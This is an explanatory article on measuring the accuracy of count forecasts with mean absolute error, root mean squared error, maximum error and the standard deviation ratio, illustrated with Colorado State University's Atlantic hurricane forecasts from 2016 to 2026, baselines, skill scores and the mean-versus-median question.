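# Judging forecasts of counts with mean absolute error, root mean squared error, maximum error and the standard deviation ratio

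## The four measures and the questions they answer

A forecast of a count predicts how many events will happen in a fixed period, such as the number of hurricanes in a season or the units of a product that a shop will sell in a month. Comparing several years of forecasts with the outcomes shows how good the forecasts were, and four measures summarize much of this comparison. Mean absolute error, root mean squared error and maximum error measure how far the forecasts missed. The standard deviation ratio compares how much the forecasts varied from year to year with how much the outcomes varied.

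The 2026 Atlantic hurricane season is a convenient example. Colorado State University, whose researchers have forecast the season every year since 1984, predicted four hurricanes in its final update on 5 August, as Klos (2026) reported in *CSU Updates Atlantic Hurricane Season Forecast for 2026*. None had formed by 4 August, according to Gilbert (2026) in *2026 Hurricane Activity Forecast 60% Below Normal*, so all four would have had to form after that date. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) lists ten named storms in *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), but only one, Isaias, reached the 74 mph winds that make a storm a hurricane.

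Taken alone, that miss doesn't count much against the forecasters. An average season has seven hurricanes, so Colorado State correctly predicted a quiet season but misjudged how quiet it would be. Even if the forecasters had the odds exactly right, and seasons with those ocean and wind conditions averaged four hurricanes, about 9% of such seasons would still end with one hurricane or none under the Poisson distribution, the standard statistical model for counts. *Error measures*, a textbook chapter on checking demand forecasts, explains that nobody can tell bad luck from a bad method by looking at a single error.

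Colorado State's own team accepts this standard. Klotzbach, Bell and Silvers (2025), in *Summary of 2025 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity*, write that success requires "sustained demonstration of real-time forecast skill over a decade or more". The same document reports that the August 2025 forecast was for eight hurricanes and five formed, so the forecast was again three too high. Two overforecasts of the same size may reflect a tendency to forecast too many hurricanes, but two years are too few to tell. The August forecasts for 2016 to 2026 supply eleven pairs of forecast and outcome, enough only to start measuring forecast performance.

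### Errors, averages and spread

A point forecast gives one number. Colorado State's forecast of four hurricanes is a point forecast, although Gilbert notes that the university presents it as a best estimate, not an exact prediction. Staletovich (2026) reports in *NOAA continues to call for slow hurricane season, with slightly fewer storms* that NOAA's August 2026 outlook instead gave a range of two to six hurricanes. All four measures need a single number for each year because their calculations begin with subtraction or an average. A count is the number of events in a fixed period, so it is always zero or a positive whole number.

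The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means an overforecast. For 2026 the error is 4 − 1 = +3. This convention is common, but many forecasters subtract the forecast from the outcome, which makes every overforecast a negative error. *Error measures* advises people to make sure they share a definition before discussing errors. The absolute error is the error without its sign, so forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2 when the outcome is 8.

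The four yearly counts 2, 4, 4 and 10 have a mean of 5, which is their sum divided by their number (20 / 4). Their median is 4, the middle value when the counts are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle values when there is an even number of counts, as here. One busy year has pulled the mean above the median, as often happens with counts.

Bias is the mean of the errors. Errors of +2 and −2 have a bias of zero, though neither forecast was right. For this reason *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists and their colleagues, warns that a bad forecast can get a perfect score for bias if its errors cancel out. A biased forecast can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an example from *Error measures*, the outcomes alternate between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias but misses by 1 every time. Forecasts that alternate between 9.5 and 11.5, in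 step with the outcomes, have a bias of −0.5 but miss by only 0.5 each time.

The standard deviation measures spread, or how far a set of numbers typically lies from its mean. The counts 2, 4, 4 and 10 have a mean of 5 and lie −3, −1, −1 and +5 from it. The squares of those distances are 9, 1, 1 and 25, and their average, called the variance, is 9. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 3. Many textbooks and spreadsheets divide the sum of squares by one less than the number of values, which here would give a standard deviation of 3.46. Either version works for a ratio of two standard deviations over the same years, because the choice cancels out if both standard deviations use the same version.

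Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each year, the forecast's difference from the average forecast is multiplied by the outcome's difference from the average outcome. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of 1 with outcomes of 2, 4 and 6, although every forecast is half the outcome. With outcomes of 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is −1.

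### The formulas, worked on four invented years

Write *f* for the forecast in a given year, *y* for the outcome, *e* = *f* − *y* for the error and *n* for the number of years. Then:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i^2}$$

$$\text{Maximum error} = \max_i |e_i| \qquad\qquad \text{SD ratio} = \frac{\text{SD}(f)}{\text{SD}(y)}$$

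MAE is the mean absolute error. RMSE is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE). SD is the standard deviation.

An invented four-year record is enough to calculate all four measures by hand. Its outcomes are the four counts above, in a different order.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
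| 2 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | +5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 36 |

The errors add up to zero, so the forecasts have no bias. They are not good forecasts for all that.

The absolute errors add up to 10, so the MAE is 10 / 4 = 2.5. This is the size of a typical miss, in the units of the thing forecast, such as events, hurricanes or sales. The University of Arizona's *Forecast 2026 hurricane activities over North Atlantic* reports an MAE of 2.2 for its hurricane forecasts in the validation years, which were held back to test the method, compared with 2.8 for forecasting the average of the past five years. The 2.2 would be hard to interpret on its own, because missing by two is poor if the count is usually three but very good if it is usually three hundred.

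For the RMSE, the squared errors add up to 36, their average is 9, and the square root of 9 is 3. RMSE is also a typical miss in the original units, but it gives large errors more weight. Year 3 accounts for half of the total absolute error but more than two thirds of the total squared error (25 out of 36). This extra weight makes RMSE higher than MAE here. RMSE is never lower than MAE, and the two are equal only when every miss has the same size. The difference in weighting also affects whether a forecaster scores better by issuing the mean or the median of what they expect.

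The maximum error, the largest miss in the record, is 5, from year 3. The other three years don't affect it as long as their errors are smaller.

The SD ratio is the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes. The forecasts have a mean of 5, and each lies exactly 2 away from it, so their standard deviation is 2. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 3, as before. The ratio is therefore 2 / 3, or 0.67, which means the forecasts varied about two thirds as much as the outcomes. A ratio of 1 would mean equal spreads, and a ratio above 1 would mean the forecasts varied more than the outcomes. Someone who forecasts the same number every year gets a ratio of 0. The ratio has no units, and it is undefined if the outcome never changes, because the denominator is then zero.

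MAE, RMSE and the maximum error are all calculated from the column of errors, which requires comparing each forecast with the outcome for the same year. The SD ratio uses only the spread of the forecasts and the spread of the outcomes, so it doesn't depend on which forecast belongs to which year. The shared table can obscure this difference.

Swapping two forecasts shows this. Suppose the forecaster had issued 7 for year 1 and 3 for year 2, the reverse of the table. The errors become +3, −7, +5 and −1. MAE rises from 2.5 to 4, RMSE from 3 to about 4.6, and the maximum error from 5 to 7. The correlation falls from 0.33 to −0.67, so the forecasts now tend to be high when the outcomes are low. The SD ratio is still 0.67, because the forecasts are still two 3s and two 7s. *Forecast verification* gives the same caution about histograms and box plots, which are charts of how a set of values is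 spread. They can show that forecasts and observations have similar distributions, but not whether the forecasts matched the observations.

That guide also has a larger worked example of ten daily temperature forecasts in degrees Celsius. The bias is 0.8, the MAE 2.8, the RMSE 3.2 and the correlation 0.914. The same ten pairs have a maximum error of 6 and an SD ratio of 0.77. The arithmetic is the same for counts, but counts cannot be negative, whereas the first observation in this example is −1 degree.

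### What is special about counts

Counts are whole numbers, but forecasts of them need not be. Klotzbach and colleagues give the 1991–2020 average as 7.2 hurricanes a season. Someone who forecast 7.2 every year would always be off by at least 0.2, because the nearest possible outcome is 7. This is harmless, and a fractional forecast can be a sensible statement of an average.

The floor at zero has larger effects. A forecast of four hurricanes can be too high by at most four, but it can be too low by any amount. Outcomes therefore tend to be skewed, bunching at the low end with a tail of unusually busy years. The skew becomes severe for rare events. *Error measures* shows three series of Poisson counts with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, all with a median of zero.

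The Poisson distribution describes how many events happen in a period when they occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the mean is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* events is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where *e* is here the constant 2.718… and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, with 0! equal to 1. With a mean of 4, the chance of no events is 1.8% and the chance of exactly one is 7.3%. Together these make the 9% that applied to the 2026 season. Colorado State's team uses the distribution too, for a related purpose. Klotzbach and colleagues fit it to the number of storms that passed within 50 miles of each stretch of coast between 1880 and 2020, and read off the odds of at least one. They also report an average of 0.5 major hurricanes a year making landfall in the continental United States. On the Poisson model that average implies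 at least one such landfall in about 39% of years, and not in half of them, because some years get two or more.

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. Counts that average 4 have a standard deviation of 2, and counts that average 9 have a standard deviation of 3, so counts vary more in busy periods than in quiet ones. Because of this scatter, a forecaster who knew the true mean and forecast it every time would still have an RMSE of about 2 when the mean is 4 and about 3 when it is 9. An overforecast of three, like that of 2026, is one and a half standard deviations when the true mean is 4 but only one when it is 9. In a record that mixes quiet and busy years, the busy years will usually account for most of the RMSE, and very likely for the maximum error, even if the forecaster was equally skilled in both.

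Actual hurricane counts are probably not Poisson with one fixed mean, because conditions change. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, suppresses Atlantic hurricanes in some years and is absent in others. Klotzbach and colleagues find that three or four measurements of the ocean and atmosphere together account for 50–60% of the variance in year-to-year hurricane activity. When the mean changes from year to year, the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution with a fixed mean. Their variance is the average of the yearly means plus the variance of those means. If half of all seasons had a mean of 4 and the other half 10, the long-run average would be 7, and a fixed Poisson mean of 7 would give a standard deviation of 2.6. The actual variance would be 7 + 9 = 16, and the standard deviation 4. A forecaster can hope to predict whether a season's mean will be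 4 or 10, but the scatter around that mean would remain even if the forecaster knew which it was.

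## Assembling forecasts, outcomes and baselines

Before calculating any of the four measures, whoever checks a forecaster has to decide what to count, which forecasts to use, where to get the outcomes and which simple forecast to use as a baseline. They should decide this before looking at the errors, because someone who has already seen the errors can usually find choices that suit the conclusion they wanted.

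### Choosing the quantity and the issue date

Colorado State forecasts several quantities for each season, and it can do well on one and badly on another. The August 2025 forecast was three hurricanes too high, but it put the season's accumulated cyclone energy (ACE) at 140, and the outcome was 133. ACE adds up the squares of storms' wind speeds every six hours, so it reflects both how strong the storms were and how long they lasted. Klotzbach and colleagues judge the 2025 forecast successful because ACE is their primary measure. That is a fair judgment of the ACE forecast, since the season had few hurricanes but three of them reached Category 5, the highest strength. In a check of hurricane counts, the error is still +3. Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *CSU 2026 Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Forecast Verification*, likewise credit their July and August forecasts with anticipating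 a well below-normal season, although the August hurricane count was also three too high.

The period also needs a definition. The official season runs from June to November, but storms sometimes form outside it. *North Atlantic tropical storm seasonal forecast 2026* (2026), from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, includes a table of past seasons in which each year runs from February to the following January. The table therefore assigns a January hurricane to the previous calendar year.

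Forecast errors also depend on the issue date. Colorado State publishes forecasts in April, June, July and August. *Summary of 2024 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2024) lists that year's forecasts as 11, 11, 12 and 12 hurricanes. Eleven formed, so the April forecast was exactly right and the August one was too high. In 2026 the later forecasts were better. *Extended Range Forecast of Atlantic Seasonal Hurricane Activity and Landfall Strike Probability* (Klotzbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives six hurricanes for April and five for June, and the August update lowered the number to four. One hurricane formed. The April forecasts for these two years have errors of 0 and +5, and the August forecasts have errors of +1 and +3. Taking the better forecast from each year gives errors of 0 and +3, but no forecaster achieved that record, because nobody knew in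 advance which month's forecast would be more accurate.

Every forecast issued on the chosen date stays in the record, including the bad ones. Unusual years stay in too, because they are part of what a forecaster is trying to predict. The choice of first year can also bias the record. The hurricane record starts in 2016, and *Summary of 2014 Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Activity* (Klotzbach and Gray, 2014) refers to a "large forecast bust" in 2013. A record that started in 2013 would probably look worse.

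### The hurricane record

The table gives Colorado State's August forecasts and the number of hurricanes that formed, followed by two baselines. A baseline is a simple forecast that any serious forecast should beat.

| Year | August forecast | Observed | Error | Constant baseline | Persistence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2017 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2018 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 7 | 10 |
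| 2019 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2020 | 12 | 14 | −2 | 7 | 6 |
| 2021 | 8 | 7 | +1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2022 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 | +2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 | +1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 7 | 11 |
| 2026 | 4 | 1 | +3 | 7 | 5 |

The observed counts for 2016 to 2025 match the Met Office table except for 2020, where a later revision adds one hurricane. The 2026 count comes from NOAA.

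An August forecast covers the whole year, so it includes any hurricanes that have already formed. Colorado State's forecast of 12 hurricanes, issued on 6 August 2024, included at least one that had already been observed, Hurricane Beryl, which reached Category 5 on 2 July. WKMG ClickOrlando's *Colorado State University's August update maintains above average hurricane season* (2025) noted that the Atlantic had yet to produce a hurricane when the 2025 forecast came out. The same was true in 2026, so neither year's forecast included a hurricane that had already formed.

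Suppose that *a* hurricanes have already formed, that the forecaster expects *f*′ more and that *y*′ more then form. The error is

$$(a + f') - (a + y') = f' - y'$$

so the early hurricanes cancel out. A forecaster gets no direct reduction in error for knowing about them. There is an indirect benefit, because the part of the season still to be predicted is smaller, and smaller counts usually scatter less.

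The early hurricanes do not cancel out of the SD ratio or the correlation. A forecaster who always expects six more hurricanes will publish a forecast of 6 in a year when none have formed by August, and 8 in a year when two have. These forecasts vary from year to year and tend to be higher in busier years, even though the forecaster cannot tell which seasons will be busy from August onwards.

A fixed baseline of 7 lacks this information, which makes it slightly too easy to beat. A fairer August baseline would add the hurricanes already seen to the average number that form later. The Met Office makes its July forecast this way, adding the storms observed from February to July to its model's forecast for August to January. The difference is usually small for Atlantic hurricanes. Klotzbach and colleagues found only five seasons since 1966, including 2024, with three or more hurricanes by 14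 August. The difference would matter more for named storms, since four of the 16 that Colorado State forecast in August 2025 had already formed.

### When an outcome changes

The outcomes can change after the season ends. Colorado State's November summaries take their counts from the National Hurricane Center's operational best track, the working record of each storm's position and strength. The center then reviews every storm, and one that peaked close to 74 mph, the hurricane threshold, may gain or lose hurricane status. Klotzbach and Gray planned to add the 2014 figures to their file of past verifications only after this review.

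The counts often stay the same after revision. The center's report on 2025 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, in *Forecast Verification Report*), published at the end of March, lists the same five hurricanes as Colorado State's November summary. The counts for 2020 did change. Colorado State University's *CSU researchers correctly predicted extremely active 2020 Atlantic hurricane season* lists six major hurricanes, those with winds of at least 111 mph. The journal article *A Hyperactive End to the Atlantic Hurricane Season October–November 2020* (2022) lists seven, and 14 hurricanes in all. The Met Office table seems to mix the two stages, with the revised count of seven major hurricanes next to an unrevised total of 13 hurricanes.

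That one hurricane changes the measures. If 2020 had 14 hurricanes, the August forecast of 12 was two too low, and the absolute errors for the eleven years add up to 19. If it had 13, the forecast was one too low, and the errors add up to 18. The standard deviation of the forecasts is 2.39 in both cases, but the standard deviation of the outcomes depends on the 2020 count.

| Hurricanes in 2020 | Sum of absolute errors | MAE | SD of outcomes | SD ratio |
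|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (revised) | 19 | 1.73 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| 13 (first count) | 18 | 1.64 | 3.03 | 0.79 |

With the older count, the same forecasts look more accurate and their spread looks closer to that of the outcomes. The choice of count affects the persistence baseline's errors for both 2020 and 2021, because the 2020 outcome is also that baseline's forecast for 2021. Two people who report MAEs of 1.73 and 1.64 for these forecasts may only be using different tables. A gap that small between two rival forecasters would also be weak evidence that one is better.

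The revised count is better to use because the aim is to compare the forecasts with what happened. For 2026, the only count so far is a provisional one, which NOAA published on 24 November, six days before the official end of the season.

### Real forecasts and hindcasts

A hindcast is a model's estimate for a past year, made from the information that would have been available at the time. Hindcasts are useful because real forecasts accumulate at only one a year. Colorado State University has a rule that it will issue a forecast only if the method has at least 30 years of successful hindcasts. It described its August 2025 forecast as having "good long-term skill when evaluated in hindcast mode".

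The people who build the model know what happened, so they can choose inputs that would have worked and adjust the weight on each one until the model's estimates fit. In the extreme case, a formula with as many adjustable numbers as there are years can usually reproduce every past count exactly, even if its inputs have nothing to do with hurricanes, but it will do badly on the first new season.

To test a model on years it wasn't fitted to, modellers commonly set some years aside until the model is built, or use cross-validation, which leaves out one year at a time, fits the model to the rest and estimates the missing year. Colorado State's June method uses both. Klotzbach and colleagues developed it on the seasons from 1979 to 2020, tested it on 2021 and 2022, and used it for real forecasts from 2023 to 2025. Its cross-validated estimates of ACE for 1979 to 2025 have a correlation of 0.66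 with the outcomes.

Cross-validation gives better evidence than a plain fit, but it isn't equivalent to 47 real forecasts. It removes a year only from the final fitting, so the modellers may still have picked the inputs after seeing how they performed over the whole period. Old relationships can also stop holding when the climate changes. Colorado State's early forecasts relied heavily on rainfall in West Africa and on the quasi-biennial oscillation, a regular reversal of the winds high above the equator. Klotzbach and Gray reported that by 2014 neither had worked in recent years and the team had replaced them.

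The University of Arizona's forecasts of named storms illustrate how much larger errors can be in real forecasts than in calibration. The university reports an MAE of 2.6 storms for the years used to calibrate its model and 3.3 for the validation years. *June update 2026 hurricane season* (Zeng and Davis, 2026) reports an average error of 4.6 for the real forecasts, which began in 2019. Some of the increase is probably because those years were harder to forecast, since 2020 alone had 30 named storms.

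All eleven forecasts in the hurricane record were published before the season's peak. It would be a mistake to fill a gap in such a record with a hindcast, or to compare these forecasts with a newer model's hindcasts as if both had been made without knowledge of the outcomes. For example, a model fitted to the seasons up to 2020 has already been fitted to the outcomes of five of the eleven years.

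Hindcasts also leave out the forecasters' judgment. They can test each method, but not a decision to give some estimates more weight than others. In June 2026, Colorado State's six methods gave estimates of 3.1 to 7.1 hurricanes, with an average of 5.3. The team gave more weight to the lower estimates because the tropical Atlantic had cooled and El Niño was developing quickly, and it forecast five hurricanes.

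### A constant and last year's count

The constant baseline forecasts seven hurricanes every year, which is the 1991–2020 average of 7.2 rounded to a whole number. Nobody could have calculated that average in 2016 because it includes the seasons from 2016 to 2020, which averaged nine hurricanes and raised the average. A baseline that uses the outcomes it is supposed to predict has an unfair advantage, as a hindcast does.

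In this case the advantage is small. Before 2016, Klotzbach and Gray used a normal value of 6.5, the median for 1981 to 2010. Removing 2016 to 2020 from the later average leaves about 6.8 for 1991 to 2015, which also rounds to 7. A forecaster in early 2016 could therefore have chosen 7 without foresight, though 6 or 6.5 would have been just as natural. The median of the eleven outcomes is also 7, so no other constant would have been harder for Colorado State's forecasts to beat on MAE.

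Persistence forecasts last year's count for this year. Its first forecast is four, because four hurricanes formed in 2015. The forecast is available in time because the center finishes most of its review months before the next August. Persistence works well for quantities that change slowly, but hurricane counts change quickly. It forecast six hurricanes for 2020, when 14 formed, and 14 for 2021, when seven formed.

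A short calculation explains why persistence is usually the weaker baseline for hurricanes. Suppose the counts have a stable mean and a variance of *σ*², and that the correlation between one year's count and the next is *ρ*. The average squared errors, over many years, are then

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{constant}} = \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{persistence}} = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

if the constant is equal to the mean. When successive years are unrelated, *ρ* is zero and persistence has twice the squared error, because last year's random scatter is added to this year's. Persistence wins only if *ρ* is above 0.5. Averaging the past five years, as the University of Arizona does for its baseline, dilutes the old scatter. With unrelated years, its squared error is only 20% higher than that of the true mean, and it can follow a slow change in the climate that a fixed constant would miss.

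### Skill scores and earlier verifications

Skill is the percentage by which a forecaster's error is smaller than that of a baseline:

$$\text{Skill} = 100\% \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecasts}}{\text{error of the baseline}}\right)$$

The forecasts' error and the baseline's error must use the same measure and cover the same years. Perfect forecasts have a skill of 100%, forecasts that only match the baseline have 0%, and forecasts worse than the baseline have negative skill. The University of Arizona's MAE of 2.2 hurricanes, against 2.8 for the five-year average, gives a skill of 21%.

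The skill score depends heavily on the baseline. In the hurricane record, the absolute errors add up to 19 for Colorado State, 25 for the constant 7 and 41 for persistence, so the forecasts have 24% skill against the constant and 54% against persistence. Against a constant of 6.5, the skill would be 31%. Reporting "54% skill" without naming the baseline would be accurate but not very informative, since persistence is so easy to beat here.

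The most detailed published check of Colorado State's early forecasts is *Assessing the Skill of Operational Atlantic Seasonal Tropical Cyclone Forecasts* (Owens and Landsea, 2003), which covers the June and August forecasts from 1984 to 2001. To keep the baseline from using seasons that forecasters had not yet seen, Owens and Landsea ended their average in 1983, the year before the first forecast, which gave a constant of 5.7 hurricanes. They also tried an average updated after each season, and it made no substantial difference. However, a fixed average can go out of date. Applied to 2016 to 2026, their 5.7 would raise Colorado State's skill on MAE to 41%, mainly because recent seasons have been busier than those before 1984.

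Owens and Landsea compared the output of Colorado State's statistical model with the forecasts that the team issued after adjusting it. For hurricanes the RMSEs were:

| Forecast | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Persistence | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Statistical model | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted forecast | 2.2 | 1.9 |

In August the adjusted forecasts had a skill of 27% against the constant and 44% against persistence. The June model without the adjustments had a skill of −27% against the constant, so forecasting 5.7 every year would have been more accurate. The forecasters' judgment evidently helped in this period, which is a good reason to check their published forecasts as well as their model's.

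Some verifications calculate skill from the MSE instead of its square root, which gives the same August forecasts a skill of about 47% against the constant. A skill score therefore needs its error measure stated next to it. Owens and Landsea found that even this improvement over the constant was not statistically significant at the 90% level with only 18 seasons.

In their results, persistence came within two hurricanes of the outcome in 72% of years, compared with 44% for the constant and 83% for the adjusted August forecasts. It benefited from runs of quiet years in the early 1990s and busy ones later in the decade. But when the count jumped from three in 1994 to 11 in 1995, it missed by eight, and errors like that gave it the highest RMSE. Persistence was therefore harder to beat than the constant on the share of years within two hurricanes, but easier on RMSE, which gives large misses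 more weight.

The choice of years also affects measured skill, because it changes the baseline's error as well as the forecaster's. *Twenty‐five years of Atlantic basin seasonal hurricane forecasts (1984–2008)* (Klotzbach and Gray, 2009) extended the period under examination by seven seasons. A rise in skill between two verifications that cover different seasons may reflect only a larger baseline error.

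Colorado State has also used a much looser test. In their 2014 summary, Klotzbach and Gray counted how often the forecasts were on the correct side of normal. The August hurricane forecasts were on the correct side in 12 of the 16 years from 1999 to 2014, as were the April and June forecasts. The test doesn't measure the size of a miss. In 2014, the August forecast was for four hurricanes and six formed. Both numbers are below the normal value of 6.5, so the forecast counted as a success even though it was two hurricanes too low.

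## Computing and reading MAE and RMSE

MAE and RMSE both depend on the size of each miss, unlike a count of forecasts on the correct side of normal. In the hurricane record, the absolute errors of Colorado State's August forecasts add up to 19 and the squared errors to 43. Dividing each sum by eleven years gives an MAE of 1.73 and an MSE of 3.91, and the square root of 3.91 is an RMSE of 1.98. The same arithmetic for the two baselines gives:

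| | Sum of absolute errors | MAE | Sum of squared errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 19 | 1.73 | 43 | 1.98 |
| Constant 7 | 25 | 2.27 | 117 | 3.26 |
| Persistence | 41 | 3.73 | 209 | 4.36 |

Colorado State has the lowest MAE and RMSE, and persistence has the highest. Colorado State's lead over the constant is much larger on RMSE, with a skill of 39%, than on MAE, with 24%. The lead also depends on 2020 and 2026, when the constant missed by seven and six hurricanes and Colorado State by only two and three. Those two years supply 52% of the constant's total absolute error and 73% of its total squared error. Over the other nine years, the constant has a smaller total absolute error than Colorado State (12 against 14) and a slightly larger total squared error (32 against 30).

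### The gap between MAE and RMSE

RMSE exceeds MAE when some misses are larger than others. The variance of any set of numbers equals the average of their squares minus the square of their average. For the absolute errors, the average of the squares is the MSE and the average is the MAE, so

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{Var}(|e|)$$

Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, attributes RMSE's greater sensitivity to outliers entirely to the variance term. In the hurricane record the terms are:

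| | RMSE² | MAE² | Variance of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast | 3.91 | 2.98 | 0.93 |
| Constant 7 | 10.64 | 5.17 | 5.47 |
| Persistence | 19.00 | 13.89 | 5.11 |

More than half of the constant forecast's squared error comes from variation in the size of its misses. It was exactly right in three years and off by one in three more, but it missed badly in the extreme seasons. The persistence forecast's misses varied in size by nearly the same amount, and its RMSE is higher because its misses were generally larger.

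The gap between RMSE and MAE is widest when one year contains all the error, and RMSE is then √*n* times MAE. With eleven years and an MAE of 1.73, the RMSE could be anything from 1.73 to 5.73.

Errors that follow a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) with a mean of zero have an RMSE about 1.25 times their MAE. The ratio in the record is 1.14 for Colorado State, 1.43 for the constant and 1.17 for persistence. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error?* (2022) recommends using this ratio as a further measure, although its derivations assume errors that are symmetric around zero. Counts near zero don't produce symmetric errors, and a ratio from eleven years is only a rough description.

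### Why the mean suits RMSE and the median suits MAE

Suppose a forecaster must predict a count *Y* with one number, *c*. The forecaster can't know the error in advance, but can average it over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Statisticians call this average the expected error and write it with an E.

For squared errors, let *μ* be the mean of *Y* and *σ*² its variance. The miss splits into two parts, the outcome's distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the forecast:

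$$Y - c = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - c)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Y-c)^2 = (Y-\mu)^2 + 2(\mu-c)(Y-\mu) + (\mu-c)^2$$

The first term on the right averages to *σ*². The middle term averages to zero, because distances from the mean always do. The last term is a fixed number. Therefore

$$\text{E}[(Y-c)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2$$

The forecaster has no control over *σ*², and the other term is zero only when *c* equals the mean.

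For absolute errors, start with a whole number *c* and raise the forecast by one. The forecast moves one further from every outcome of *c* or less, and one closer to every outcome above *c*. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

$$P(Y \le c) - P(Y > c)$$

Raising a whole-number forecast *c* by one lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above *c* than at or below it. This stops being true at the median, where the chance of *c* or less reaches one half. The expected absolute error is linear between neighbouring whole numbers, so a fractional forecast can never have a lower expected error than both of its neighbours.

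The eleven hurricane counts show both results, if each count is treated as equally likely. Raising a constant forecast from 6 to 7 moves it closer to eight outcomes and further from three, so the total absolute error falls from 30 to 25. Raising it again to 8 moves it closer to five and further from six, so the total rises to 26. The best constant for MAE is therefore the median, 7. Forecasting the mean, 7.64, would have given a slightly higher MAE than forecasting 7 (2.33 against 2.27) but a slightly lower RMSE (3.20 against 3.26).

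### Consistent measures

An error measure is consistent for the mean if, whatever forecasters believe, no number has a better expected score under their beliefs than the mean of those beliefs. It is strictly consistent if every other number has a worse expected score. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median. RMSE is the square root of the MSE, so it ranks forecasters in the same order.

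Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows what can happen when the forecast and the measure don't match. Gneiting simulated the daily value of a volatile asset and invented three people to forecast it. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean each day. The optimist always forecasts 5, and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 days they scored:

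| Forecaster | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist, who ignores the market, narrowly beats the statistician on MAE. The asset's value is usually small and occasionally very large, so its median is less than half its mean. A fourth forecaster in the simulation knows only what the statistician knows but reports the median when the measure is MAE, and has an MAE of 0.86, clearly the lowest. The statistician lost because the forecast did not match the measure, and better knowledge of the market would not have helped. Held and Meyer (2018) point out in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, a chapter on predicting epidemics, that the same lesson applies outside finance.

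Forecasters often don't know which number to report, because the people who ask for "a forecast" seldom say which they want. Gneiting proposes that whoever evaluates the forecasts either announce the error measure in advance, so that forecasters can report the number that suits it, or ask for a particular feature, such as the mean, and use a measure that is consistent for it. Stephan Kolassa, a forecasting researcher at the software company SAP, makes the same argument about business forecasts in *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition.

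The purpose of the forecast should determine the choice of feature. In their guide for actuaries, *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023) recommend choosing the feature before the measure. An insurer that sets prices needs the mean, because the means for individual policies add up to the mean for the total. If 10,000 policies average 0.1 claims each, the insurer should expect about 1,000 claims. The median for each policy may well be zero, in which case adding up the medians would give a forecast of no claims at all.

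Colorado State calls its hurricane forecast a best estimate, which could mean a mean or a median. The ambiguity matters little here, because the median of a Poisson count is always within 0.7 of its mean, and the two are equal for means of 4 and 7. A difference of 0.7 would matter much more if the mean were only 0.5.

### When forecasting zero wins

Major hurricanes make landfall in the continental United States about 0.5 times a year on average. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the chance of none in a given year is 61%, of one 30%, and of two or more 9%. One person could forecast zero every year, and another could forecast the true mean of 0.5.

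The person who forecasts zero misses by the number of landfalls, so their MAE is the mean, 0.50. Their expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and their RMSE is the square root of that, 0.87.

A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.5 if there are zero or one landfalls, by 1.5 if there are two, and so on. Weighted by probability, these errors average 0.61, which is the MAE. The expected squared error is the variance, 0.5, so the RMSE is 0.71.

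| Forecast every year | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The ranking reverses. Zero wins on MAE although it is always the same forecast and would be useless to anyone preparing for landfalls.

The reversal happens for every sufficiently rare count. If the Poisson mean *λ* is below 1, someone who forecasts *λ* has an expected absolute error of 2*λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, while someone who forecasts zero has one of *λ*. Zero is better when

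$$\lambda < 2\lambda e^{-\lambda}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad e^{-\lambda} > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda < \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

The left side of the middle inequality is the chance of no events. When that chance is above one half, the median is zero, so forecasting zero minimizes the expected absolute error.

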